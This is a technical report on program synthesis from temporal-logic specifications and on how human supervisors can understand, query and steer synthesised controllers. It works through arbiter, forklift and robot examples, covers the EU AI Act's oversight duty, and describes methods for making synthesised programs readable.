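# How human supervisors can understand and question automatically written behaviour

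## From a specification to a running system: the basic ideas

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, which is an engineer's precise statement of what the program must do and must never do. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957, and for decades it was studied mostly by theorists. Today synthesis tools build controllers for robots and hardware, planners choose sequences of actions, training processes produce policies, and language models write code on request. People still set these systems their tasks, watch them work and step in when something goes wrong, even though no person wrote the resulting programs and often no one has read them. These supervisors need more than a proof that a program meets its specification, because they also have to predict what it will do next and notice when the specification itself was wrong.

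### Specifying an arbiter

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use a small example that fits on a page. Two processes share one resource, say a printer, and an arbiter controls their access to it. The arbiter has two inputs, r1 and r2, which the processes switch on to request the resource, and two outputs, the grants g1 and g2. Time runs in steps, and at each step every signal is either on or off. The specification consists of three formulas:

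- G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2). At every step, at least one of the two grants is off. (The processes never have the printer together.)
- G(r1 → F g1). Whenever process 1 makes a request, it receives a grant at that step or at some later one.
- G(r2 → F g2). The same for process 2.

The formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs, which is assumed to be endless. The signs ¬, ∨, ∧ and → mean "not", "or", "and" and "if … then", as usual. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and p U q means that q will happen and that p holds until it does. Operators can be nested. GF p ("always eventually p"), which is important below, means that p happens infinitely often. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis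 for robot planning and control*, write GF kitchen for a robot that must keep returning to the kitchen, and G wifi for one that must stay within range of the router.

The first arbiter formula is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The other two are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact definitions. If a trace violates a safety property, there is a step after which no continuation can repair the violation, so an observer can point to the step at which both grants were on. For a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. An observer can therefore never point to a step at which process 1 has waited too long, because the grant might still come. The formulas allow any finite delay before a grant,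 so an engineer who wants a deadline has to add one to the specification.

### Synthesis as a game

Building an arbiter is a different task from checking a finished one against the formulas. In his lecture slides *Synthesis*, Bloem (2020) distinguishes a checker, which passively judges existing behaviour, from a system, which must actively produce correct behaviour. Producing correct behaviour is hard because the arbiter controls only half of the signals.

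Theorists treat synthesis as a game between two players, the environment and the system. In each round the environment sets the inputs, then the system sets the outputs, and the game never ends. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing outputs that wins against every possible sequence of inputs. If the system has one, the specification is realizable, and the strategy is the program.

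A specification can be free of contradictions and still be unrealizable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah show this by adding a third input to the arbiter, a, which indicates when the resource is accessible, and the formula G(¬a → ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2), which forbids grants while a is off. Some traces satisfy the whole specification, for instance one in which a is always on. But the environment can send r1 once and then keep a off forever. The arbiter must then eventually grant process 1's request but is never allowed to, and no program can avoid this. Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* gives the everyday example of a coffee machine that must brew for the two cycles after someone presses start, but must also stop brewing immediately and permanently when someone presses the power button. No program can meet both requirements if someone presses the two buttons at the same time.

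The engineer can repair the arbiter's specification by guaranteeing less or by assuming more about the environment. Kress-Gazit and Torfah assume more, adding GF a, which means that the resource becomes accessible infinitely often. Like the repaired specification, most practical specifications are implications. If the assumptions about the environment's behaviour hold, the system must meet its guarantees.

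A winning strategy for an LTL specification needs only finite memory, so it can be written as a finite-state machine. This is usually a Mealy machine, whose output at each step depends on its current state and the current input. Here is one for the original arbiter, without the signal a. Each cell gives the output and then the next state.

| State | No request | r1 only | r2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
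| Idle | none, Idle | g1, Idle | g2, Idle | g1, 2 waits |
| 2 waits | g2, Idle | g2, 1 waits | g2, Idle | g2, 1 waits |
| 1 waits | g1, Idle | g1, Idle | g1, 2 waits | g1, 2 waits |

The machine is provably correct because no cell contains two grants, and a request that is not granted at once is granted at the next step, whatever the input. Engineers call a program "correct by construction" when the method that produced it guarantees such a proof. Many other machines satisfy the same three formulas, including some that the engineer would not want. When no machine satisfies them, the tool can show that too. *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) describes this for robotics, where the user gets either a controller or a proof that the task is impossible.

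### GR(1), and why robotics uses it

In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that the worst-case running time of synthesis from full LTL is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes that automaton deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger again. A bound of the form 2^(2^n) is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5; each further unit of length squares it. Bloem and colleagues recall that this result gave synthesis a reputation as hopeless and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

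Their own answer was to restrict the language. The fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", has a winning condition of a fixed form:

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn)

If the environment makes each of the conditions p1 to pm true infinitely often, the system must make each of q1 to qn true infinitely often. Both sides may also have conditions on the first step and conditions that must hold at every step. The p's and q's contain no temporal operators.

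The arbiter's response formulas need a small change to fit this form. Suppose that a process keeps its request on until the grant arrives. Then "every request of process 1 is eventually granted" is equivalent to GF(¬r1 ∨ g1), which means that infinitely often process 1 either has no request or has its grant. If a request went unanswered forever, r1 would stay on and g1 off from that point, and the condition would fail. Bloem and colleagues use the same technique in a specification for a lift. One of its assumptions about the environment is that a pressed button stays lit until the lift reaches that floor. The system must move the lift at most one floor at a time and serve every call.

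With m assumptions, n guarantees and N possible states, their algorithm needs on the order of m·n·N² steps, where each step operates on a whole set of states at once. This is a great improvement, but N counts the combinations of signal values, so it doubles with each signal added. The four-signal arbiter has 16 states, while a system with 24 signals has nearly 17 million. Bloem and colleagues were still able to use the method to synthesise an arbiter for an industrial design, the AMBA bus, which connects components on a chip.

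An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller could in principle meet its specification by exploiting a broken assumption. For example, it could grant the printer to both processes because the environment had failed to do its part. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that GR(1) uses a stricter reading. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if the environment violates its liveness assumptions.

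Roboticists adopted GR(1) partly because it requires less computation and partly because its form suits the work, since what a robot can be guaranteed to do nearly always depends on what its surroundings do. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) generated controllers for tasks such as search and rescue from a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task written in a fragment of LTL. The robot was guaranteed to achieve the task in any of those environments. The fragment is less expressive than full LTL, but according to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1), it covers most of the patterns that specifications commonly use. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, however, and Tumova and colleagues list imperfect models of the robot and its environment among the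 main obstacles to using synthesis outside the laboratory.

### Other automatic authors

Most tools that write behaviour automatically, such as planners, are not synthesis tools. In the simplest case, a planner takes a map of states and actions in which each action has a predictable result, and returns a path through it. If the task never ends, the path is usually a finite sequence of actions followed by a loop. There is no opponent, and the plan is correct as long as the world matches the map.

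Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores behaviour, whereas synthesis starts from a specification. The system tries actions, and training shifts it towards those that scored well. The result is a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Training produces no proof that the policy will always behave as intended. An arbiter trained with a heavy penalty for double grants might run for a million steps without issuing one, then issue one on a pattern of requests that never came up in training.

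A language model can start from as little as an informal request in English. Andrej Karpathy's term "vibe coding" describes the loosest version of this. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) defines it as a process in which the developer states an intention, the model writes the code, and the developer accepts it with little or no review. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) notes that such output comes with no guarantees, so the user has to check it.

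The difference from classical synthesis shrinks when a program does the checking. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model reads a temporal specification and writes a circuit. A model checker, a tool that examines every possible execution, then either proves the circuit correct or returns a counterexample for the language model to work from. A circuit that passes is as thoroughly proved as one from a classical tool. With two rounds of feedback, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 problems in the 2025 synthesis competition, while the winning dedicated tool had solved 1,297. Two months earlier, Egolf and colleagues had found dedicated tools well ahead on this kind of problem, but they ran an older model once per problem, with a modest reasoning budget and no feedback.

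The step from English to formula has no such safeguard. *Natural Synthesis* also used a model to translate 57 English descriptions into formal specifications and compared the results with specifications written by hand. About 9 translations were proved equivalent and about 9 different, about 13 were not well-formed, and the comparison ran out of time on the remaining 26. A translation that differs is not always wrong, since the English may have been ambiguous, but then somebody has to decide which reading was intended.

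### The supervisor

The supervisor is the person who sets the task, watches the system and can intervene. The idea comes from research on aircraft, power plants and undersea robots. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine specialists tried to describe what is left for a human operator to do once a computer runs the process. Its account has five stages. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) labels them plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn, and adapts them for people who supervise coding agents.

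For the arbiter, the stages might go as follows. The supervisor decides that two departments should share a printer fairly (plan) and writes the three formulas from which a tool builds the controller (teach). She watches requests and grants go by (monitor). When a department sends an enormous job, she blocks its grants by hand for an hour (intervene). Afterwards she concludes that the specification should have limited how long one process may hold the printer (learn), and plans again. Sheridan and Hennessy describe faster and slower loops within this cycle: making small adjustments during monitoring takes moments, returning from intervening to teaching takes longer, and going from learning back to planning takes longest.

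They also point out that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it. The system should therefore supply the information needed for a decision and no more, in the most understandable form. It should also let the operator ask about the past ("what happened when") and possible futures ("what would happen if").

A supervisor may want to read the system's behaviour, question it while it runs, or change it, and each requires a different property. A system is comprehensible if a given person can correctly predict and explain its behaviour for a given purpose. The definition includes the person and the purpose because the table above, for example, is comprehensible to an engineer who wants to know the longest possible wait, but perhaps not to a department head who wants to know why her job is late. A system is queryable if a person can ask about its state,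 specifications and reasons and get correct answers she can use. It is steerable if she can change its behaviour in the way she intends.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. The table is easy to read, but if the chip that implements it keeps no record, a supervisor cannot find out from the chip why process 2 waited at noon. A neural network may be impossible for anyone to read, yet a monitor, a small program that follows the trace, can run beside it and report correctly whether two grants have ever coincided. A supervisor can use an off switch to steer a system crudely even if she can neither understand nor question it. To steer it more finely, she usually needs to understand or question it. If she adds a formula to the arbiter's specification and runs the tool again, the new machine will satisfy that formula, but it may also behave differently in situations she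 did not mean to change, because the tool can choose any machine that meets the specification.

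## Why a correct program still needs someone who understands it

A proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah say this is why developers still need to understand a correct program, because studying its behaviour helps them find out what the specification left out. If an engineer demands too much, the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable, but if she demands too little, it returns a program and a proof with no sign of trouble.

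### Choices the specification leaves open

The three arbiter formulas are too weak, because two very different machines satisfy them. The request-driven arbiter grants the printer to whichever process requests it, and serves process 1 first if both request it at once. (The table in the previous section describes a machine of this kind.) The alternating arbiter ignores requests and switches on g1 and g2 in turn, forever.

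Both arbiters come with the same guarantee. The alternating arbiter grants every request within one step, but when only one department has work, it reserves the printer for the other department half of the time. A supervisor who looked only at waiting times would miss this waste. The request-driven arbiter avoids it, but serves department 2 second whenever both departments request an idle printer at the same moment. This priority came from the synthesis tool, and the engineer may never have thought about it.

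Even specialists writing about the difficulty of specification can make a mistake in an example with two processes. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest excluding the alternating arbiter by replacing the implication with an equivalence, G(r1 ↔ F g1), so that grants come only where there are requests. Read literally, this formula excludes every other arbiter too. If r1 is off at the first step, the formula forbids all grants to process 1 from then on, and if r1 comes on at the second step, the formula requires one. If processes instead keep their requests on until the grant arrives, as in the GR(1) version of the example, then G(g1 → r1), "no grant without a request", is enough to exclude the alternating arbiter.

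A specification can be called complete if every program that satisfies it is also correct by the user's intentions. No tool can check this, because nobody has written those intentions down anywhere but in the specification. A tool can at most mark which choices in a program the specification required, and leave a person to judge the rest.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A program satisfies a formula vacuously if part of the formula plays no role in making it true. Deleting the request from G(r1 → F g1) leaves the stronger formula GF g1, which requires that process 1 receive grants infinitely often, whether or not it requests them. The alternating arbiter also satisfies GF g1, so it satisfies the original formula vacuously. The request-driven arbiter does not satisfy GF g1, because it never grants anything on a trace without requests.

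Kress-Gazit and Torfah argue that a good synthesis procedure would look for a program that uses every part of the specification. That would usually be an improvement, but vacuity is only evidence of a mistake. An engineer with two equally busy departments might prefer strict alternation because it is very easy to predict. To decide, she has to know that the machine alternates and be familiar with the departments.

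### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A controller can also satisfy its specification by making one of the assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player is injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

The same paper gives a specification for an arbiter with a single process. The operator W is a weaker form of U. The formula p W q means that p holds until q happens, or forever if q never does.

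(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

The assumptions are that requests keep coming and that, after each request, the process waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is that every request eventually receives a grant. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the process must wait forever, so requests stop coming. That makes an assumption false, so the implication from the assumptions to the guarantee is true. The stricter reading used in GR(1) does not prevent this, because it protects safety guarantees and "eventually" is a liveness guarantee.

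A correct controller can make a robot look malicious. In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) specified a robot that patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid, which it shares with a moving obstacle that might be a person. They had to assume that the obstacle would eventually move away after a long time next to the robot, because otherwise it could block the robot forever. When the obstacle stood in a corner, the controller from ordinary GR(1) synthesis often steered the robot towards the obstacle to pen it in. A cornered obstacle cannot move away, so the assumption fails and the specification no longer requires the robot to patrol.

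*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes the problem on a real machine, a Lego forklift that was supposed to carry cargo between stations. An early specification assumed that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and that the forklift eventually leaves a station if it drives forward. In some runs the forklift stopped and never moved again, because the controller drove it forward and, if it was still at the station one step later, stopped it for good. Standing still froze the sensor reading, so the forklift could never leave the station and the second assumption could not hold.

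Maoz and Ringert worked this out by having the tool label each transition of the controller with the part of the specification that accounted for it. That controller had 80 states. The final versions had 3,412 and 2,888, which made them impractical to inspect by hand.

Specifications without this flaw are called well-separated, a term Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced in 2010. In a well-separated specification, the system cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions. An engineer can test for this with the ordinary synthesis algorithm. She keeps the assumptions, drops the system's initial and safety guarantees, and replaces its liveness guarantees with one that nothing can satisfy. The system can then win only by making the environment break an assumption. If it has a winning strategy from at least one state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

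Ehlers and colleagues changed the synthesis algorithm instead. In every state, their cooperative controllers must leave open some continuation in which both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. A cooperative robot may corner the obstacle for a while but must let it out again. The computation stays in the same complexity class as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The engineer also doesn't have to write an exception for each possible exploit, an approach Ehlers and colleagues consider self-defeating because exploits can be numerous and hard to find.

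In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, a desirable system is correct and cooperative, does as well as it can when assumptions fail, and keeps trying for goals that it cannot guarantee. Standard synthesis from LTL achieves only correctness, and each alternative the paper reviews falls short on at least one of these four properties.

### Assumptions that fail in the field

Assumptions can also fail when the controller does nothing to cause the failure. Maoz and Ringert at first assumed that whenever the forklift turns, its distance sensor will be clear at the next step. They inspected the controller and found nothing wrong with it. Then the forklift drove into a corner, turned to face another wall, and stopped. They weakened the assumption to say that the sensor will be clear eventually, and the forklift then turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away.

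Bad sensor readings did more harm. One version of the controller ran about twenty times a second, without waiting for the forklift to stop moving. When its station sensor falsely reported a station, the forklift stopped to drop its cargo, but the next reading showed no station, which broke the assumption about constant readings. The forklift then went into an endless loop of stopping. Another assumption allowed at most two low obstacles between stations. A flickering distance sensor reported more than two, and from then on the forklift drove forward without stopping for obstacles. The proof was still valid in both cases, because it covered the controller's behaviour only while the assumptions held.

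*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* imagines an air traffic system that works on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller whose guarantees apply only while the assumption holds may stop serving any of them. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu synthesise controllers that tolerate up to k violations of safety assumptions, provided there are quiet periods between them for recovery. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair a robot's controller after a violation, and a monitor can report the violation when it occurs. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* also describes a scheme by Li and colleagues, in which the controller detects that the environment may be heading towards a situation it cannot handle and calls a human operator some steps in advance. This short warning is useful only if the operator already knows roughly what the controller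 is doing.

### Realizable controllers that never reach their goal

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, followed synthesised controllers from the specification to a flying robot. These high-level controllers start capabilities such as planning a path, gripping an object or flying a trajectory, and each capability reports whether it has completed or failed. From a description of the capabilities and the task, the pipeline generates a GR(1) specification, optionally tests it for well-separation, and synthesises a Mealy machine. It then audits the machine, merges equivalent states, and translates the result into a state machine that runs under ROS 2, a common software framework for robots.

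The team tried this in four domains: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that fetches butter and bread, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. The coffee maker and the fetching robot each had a simpler and a harder version, for six comparisons in total.

The team mainly varied how the specification treats failure. If a capability may fail every time, no controller can guarantee that the task will be finished, so the specification has to cover retries. The Fair-Outcome setting adds an assumption meant to stop the environment from failing every attempt. The System-Goal setting weakens the guarantee, requiring only that, infinitely often, either the controller reaches its goal or an attempt fails. Either setting can use a "pending" flag, which stays on from when a capability starts until it completes. The team also compared two encodings, a separate signal for each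 capability (one-hot) and a single number that selects one (enumerated).

| Setting | Coffee maker (both versions) | River crossing | Fetching | Fetching, with doors to open | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-Goal | controller | controller | controller | controller | controller |
| System-Goal, flag | controller | controller | controller | controller (one-hot unfinished) | controller |
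| Fair-Outcome | controller | unrealizable | unrealizable | unrealizable (one-hot unfinished) | controller |
| Fair-Outcome, flag | controller | controller | trap | trap (one-hot unfinished) | trap |

"Controller" means the pipeline produced an executable controller. "Trap" means the specification was realizable, but the strategy could enter a region from which it could never reach the goal.

The traps came from a sensible attempt at repair. Without the flag, the Fair-Outcome assumption for movement is GF(started → X completed). After each failed movement, the fetching robot has to log the failure before it tries again. It starts no movement while logging, so the implication is true at that step. The environment can therefore make every movement fail and still satisfy the assumption, so no controller can guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. The coffee maker avoids this problem because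 it can retry immediately, and the quadcopter avoids it because an orderly abort counts as reaching its goal.

With the flag, the assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed). The flag stays on during logging, so those steps no longer count toward satisfying the assumption, and the specification is now realizable. But a capability can complete only if the controller starts it. If the controller never tries to move again after one failure, the flag stays on forever and completion is impossible. This violates the environment assumption, so the controller is no longer required to bring the butter.

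In one such strategy, the fetching robot got stuck in a loop of three states, repeatedly trying to put an item down and never moving. This was one of twelve traps in that strategy. In the version without doors, all 44 trials of this setting contained a trap, and neither the size of the specification nor the computing time indicated that one was present. The team also tried adding a guarantee that the controller must keep retrying pending capabilities. The trap remained, because once the assumption is broken, the controller no longer has to meet any of its guarantees, including the added one.

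The auditor found these traps by treating the finished machine as a graph. It checks that activations and outcomes follow the agreed protocol, that no reachable state is a dead end, and that the goal can be reached from every loop. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, and a confirmed defect stops the pipeline before the strategy becomes an executable controller. However, a loop with an exit passes even if the robot never takes the exit. A person must also define the goal. For the quadcopter the goal was "finished or failed", so a pass means that the flight can always end in a programmed way, which may be an abort.

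The test for well-separation was less reliable. It flagged every specification for the fetching robot except the simplest, including those whose controllers worked. In five cases from the version without doors, the only cause was the wording of a rule against carrying two items at once. When the team rewrote the rule to refer to the next step instead of the current one, the warnings disappeared and the synthesised strategies stayed the same. Conner and colleagues therefore use this test for diagnosis and allow only the auditor to block a controller.

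System-Goal without the flag was the only setting that gave executable controllers under both encodings in all six comparisons. The researchers recommend it together with the enumerated encoding and an audit of every strategy. With the flag, System-Goal fell short of this result only because one computation did not finish within ten hours, so the objection to the flag there is computing time. The encoding can also greatly affect synthesis time. In single runs of the fetching task with doors, synthesis took about seven hours with one-hot signals and four minutes with the enumerated encoding. The recommended setting also guarantees less than a user might think. The controller reaches its goal if only finitely many attempts fail, but if attempts keep failing forever, it may never reach the goal and still be correct.

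The team then flew the quadcopter more than a dozen times, using a controller from each encoding. Both completed the course under normal conditions. On several flights the external position tracking dropped out and the flight software aborted the trajectory. The controller then logged the failure, landed the drone and disarmed it, as the audited strategy prescribed. The team did not count outcomes systematically, so the flights are evidence that the controllers run on real hardware but provide little evidence of how reliable they are. Under the specification, if take-off reports a failure, the operator has to decide whether the drone is in the air anyway and should continue, or whether to abort. To decide well, the operator has to know what the controller will do next.

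### The case for relying on the proof

Hand-written programs disappoint too, often for worse reasons. In *Paulo Tabuada on program synthesis for cyber-physical systems*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tabuada, a control engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes rules that two colleagues wrote for a walking robot. The rules worked on flat ground but failed on uneven terrain. Each rule was common sense, but nobody could predict how the rules together would affect the robot's motion, and a small change to them produced completely different behaviour. Tabuada's group instead built a finite-state model of the robot and synthesised a program that meets its specification whatever the terrain.

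Tabuada also argues that synthesis has a better chance of scaling up than checking finished programs. Programmers can write programs in so many ways that no verification method can handle them all. Synthesis restricts programs to a narrower class of designs for which guarantees are available, but their behaviour is more conservative. For example, a self-driving car might be able to act when a delay exceeds a threshold, but not on the average of several delays.

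This is a strong argument for synthesis over hand-coding, and it shows that people can write a program without understanding it. It is a weaker argument that supervisors don't need to understand the program. The program is guaranteed to be correct only relative to the model and the specification, and the forklift's problems came from those two.

In response to a narrower objection, that a synthesis tool's job is to deliver correct programs and not readable ones, Kress-Gazit and Torfah argue that people need to understand the result in order to write good specifications. Hardly any programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces, and they can ignore it because the source code already fixes what the program does. The arbiter's specification, however, left open who goes first. The objection still has some support, because the auditor found the traps without anyone having to read a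 strategy of a hundred states. A supervisor may not need a readable program if she has other ways to find out how it behaves.

Researchers at CPEC, a German centre for "perspicuous computing" founded in 2019, want means of explanation built into systems from the start. They argue that people are losing the ability to understand and control software because current systems compute results but contain nothing designed to explain them. In a keynote abstract in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), Holger Hermanns of Saarland University connects this lack of understanding with the diesel emissions scandal and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft. The examples fit the diagnosis only in part, because in both cases some people understood the software, though the people who had to supervise it did not. Engineers at the car makers knew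 what the emissions software did and hid it from regulators, and Boeing had left the flight-control function involved in the crashes out of the pilots' manuals.

### The legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

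Under the Act as adopted, this duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers therefore have to check the current consolidated text to see which date applies.

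It is debatable whether a synthesised controller counts as an AI system. The Act's recitals exclude systems that run only on rules defined by people, but include logic-based methods that infer from a symbolic description of a task. Synthesis seems closer to the included methods, since people write the specification and an algorithm derives the rules.

Article 14 does not require overseers to read a program. An overseer who knew that a single false station reading could make the forklift stop forever would understand one of its relevant limitations without looking at any of the controller's 2,888 states.

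## Making synthesised programs readable

A programmer can write an arbiter for two processes as a short loop that grants process 1 the printer if it is requesting it, then does the same for process 2, and repeats. This works as long as each process keeps its request on until the grant arrives, and a third process needs only one more "if". Kress-Gazit and Torfah print these hand-written programs next to the ones produced by Acacia+, a synthesis tool. The synthesised arbiter has 4 states for two processes and 15 for three, and each state has its own conditions on the requests. When no process is requesting the printer, the synthesised two-process program keeps granting it to process 1, and the three-process program keeps granting it to process 2. The three formulas allow this, but an engineer would probably like to know about it without having to trace the branches.

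Synthesised machines can be much larger than necessary, and the excess can grow with the size of the problem. In *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Klein (2016) ran Acacia+ on the arbiter module of the AMBA bus and got machines with 26, 111 and 470 states for two, three and four clients, although machines with 2, 3 and 4 states satisfy the same specifications. They ask why an engineer should trust a program synthesised from a formula she may have misunderstood more than a hand-written one she understands well. The obvious remedy is to inspect the program, but current tools make that very hard.

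Tools usually compress large machines into circuits of logic gates or into binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD tests one bit at a time, always in the same order, and ends in yes or no. To store a strategy, the tool builds a BDD that takes a state and an action and ends in yes if the strategy includes that pair.

*Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how a binary decision diagram (BDD) can hide the point of a strategy. A state has three bits, and the action is 0 or 1. The strategy takes action 0 in states 000 and 111, and action 1 in 010 and 100. No other state occurs. A person would say that the action is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is on, and would ignore the third bit. A BDD, however, has to define an output for every combination of bits. If the tool lists the four correct state-action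 pairs and treats everything else as "no", the diagram has to test the third bit to tell 000 from 001, even though 001 never occurs. The size of a BDD also depends heavily on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete.

Circuits have a similar drawback. No single gate contains the rule that process 1 goes first, because several gates and memory bits produce it together.

### Searching for a smaller machine

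Bounded synthesis, developed by Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe, limits the size of the machine it produces. The engineer supplies an LTL specification and a number n, and the tool looks for a correct machine with n states. If none exists, it tries n + 1, so the first machine it finds has the fewest states possible.

To search for a correct machine, the tool first translates the negation of the specification into an automaton that recognises incorrect traces. A machine is incorrect if, when it runs alongside this automaton, the automaton can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. To rule this out, the tool attaches a number to every reachable pair of machine state and automaton state. The number may never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters a marked state. A loop containing a marked state would need numbers that rise forever, which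 is impossible in a finite machine. The tool writes the unknown machine, the numbers and these rules as one large propositional formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist.

Bounded cycle synthesis also limits the number of cycles in the machine. A cycle is a route that returns to its starting state without visiting any other state twice. Even a small machine can have many cycles, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. The tool therefore adds constraints based on a counting algorithm from 1970. The algorithm unfolds all routes from one state into a tree, counts those that lead back to that state, deletes the state and moves on to the next. The solver has to produce these trees together with the machine.

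Finkbeiner and Klein compared the methods on TBURST4, a component of the AMBA bus controller:

| Method | States | Cycles | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia+ | 14 | 61 | 0.6 |
| Bounded synthesis | 7 | 19 | 8.3 |
| Bounded cycle synthesis | 7 | 7 | 206.6 |

The paper describes 7 cycles as the minimum, but in its experiment the check that 6 cycles are impossible did not finish within the 1,000-second limit. On most of the other benchmarks, limiting the number of cycles added little to the running time.

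The machine with the fewest states does not always have the fewest cycles. Finkbeiner and Klein construct a family of specifications for which the smallest machine has 2k + 1 states and 2^k cycles, while adding one state reduces the cycles to one. For k = 10, the smallest machine has 21 states and 1,024 cycles, while a machine with 22 states has a single cycle. An engineer who wants a simple machine should therefore not insist on the fewest states.

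A simple machine may still be the wrong one. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, applied the method to the three arbiter formulas. One solution, with two states and three cycles, keeps granting the resource to the same process until the other requests it. The solution with the fewest states and cycles is the alternating arbiter, which has two states and one cycle, but Finkbeiner and Klein concede that it may not be the best choice for an application. Minimising size makes this kind of result more likely, because taking requests into account requires more states or cycles. The method is therefore best used once the specification excludes unwanted programs.

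Bounded cycle synthesis also handles smaller specifications than Acacia+ can. Finkbeiner and Klein suggest that a programmer split a system into modules small enough to inspect, and write a specification for a module whenever that is easier than writing its code.

### Decision trees

A decision tree takes a finished strategy and presents it as a series of tests. Each inner node contains a condition and each leaf an action. The table of the request-driven arbiter at the start of this report has twelve cells, but its choice of output fits into one short list:

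- If process 1 is waiting, switch on g1.
- Otherwise, if process 2 is waiting, switch on g2.
- Otherwise, if r1 is on, switch on g1.
- Otherwise, if r2 is on, switch on g2.
- Otherwise, leave both grants off.

One further rule covers the memory. If a process requests the printer and does not get it at that step, it is waiting at the next step. The order of the third and fourth lines now shows that process 1 has priority. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) divides controllers with memory in the same way, using some trees for the actions and others for the changes of memory.

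Brázdil and colleagues build their trees with a standard learning algorithm. In every reachable state, the action the strategy takes counts as a good example and all other actions count as bad ones. At each node, the algorithm chooses the test that best separates good examples from bad, which is the one that gives the resulting groups the lowest average entropy, weighted by group size. A group's entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of good examples. It is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all examples are alike.

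In machine learning, programmers usually stop growing a decision tree early and accept a few errors, which keeps the tree small and helps it generalise. A tree that represents a strategy in a game against the environment must reproduce the strategy exactly, because the environment can steer towards the one state where the tree is wrong. This is difficult when an action is right only if two bits agree. Neither bit alone separates right actions from wrong ones, so the standard algorithm splits at random. Brázdil and colleagues let the algorithm look two tests ahead, which was usually enough.

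They tried the method on controllers that schedule washing cycles in a system of several tanks. In all 394 cases where a controller existed, the tree was smaller than the best BDD from 1,000 random bit orders, with about a quarter as many nodes on average. For two tanks and a short emptying delay, the tree was small enough to read. When the permitted delay before filling a tank changed from 7 to another value p, the tree stayed the same except that p and p − 1 replaced 7 and 6, while the BDDs changed considerably, even in size.

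A decision tree with few nodes can still be hard to read, however. In one case where no correct controller existed, the researchers represented the environment's winning strategy. The game had 27,919 states, and the strategy took 554 nodes as a BDD but only 5 as a tree. An optional heuristic reduced the tree to 1 node, but it did so by joining several conditions with "or", and a reader still has to understand all of them. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *dtControl2+ε* that comprehensibility depends on the complexity of the conditions as well as the size of the tree.

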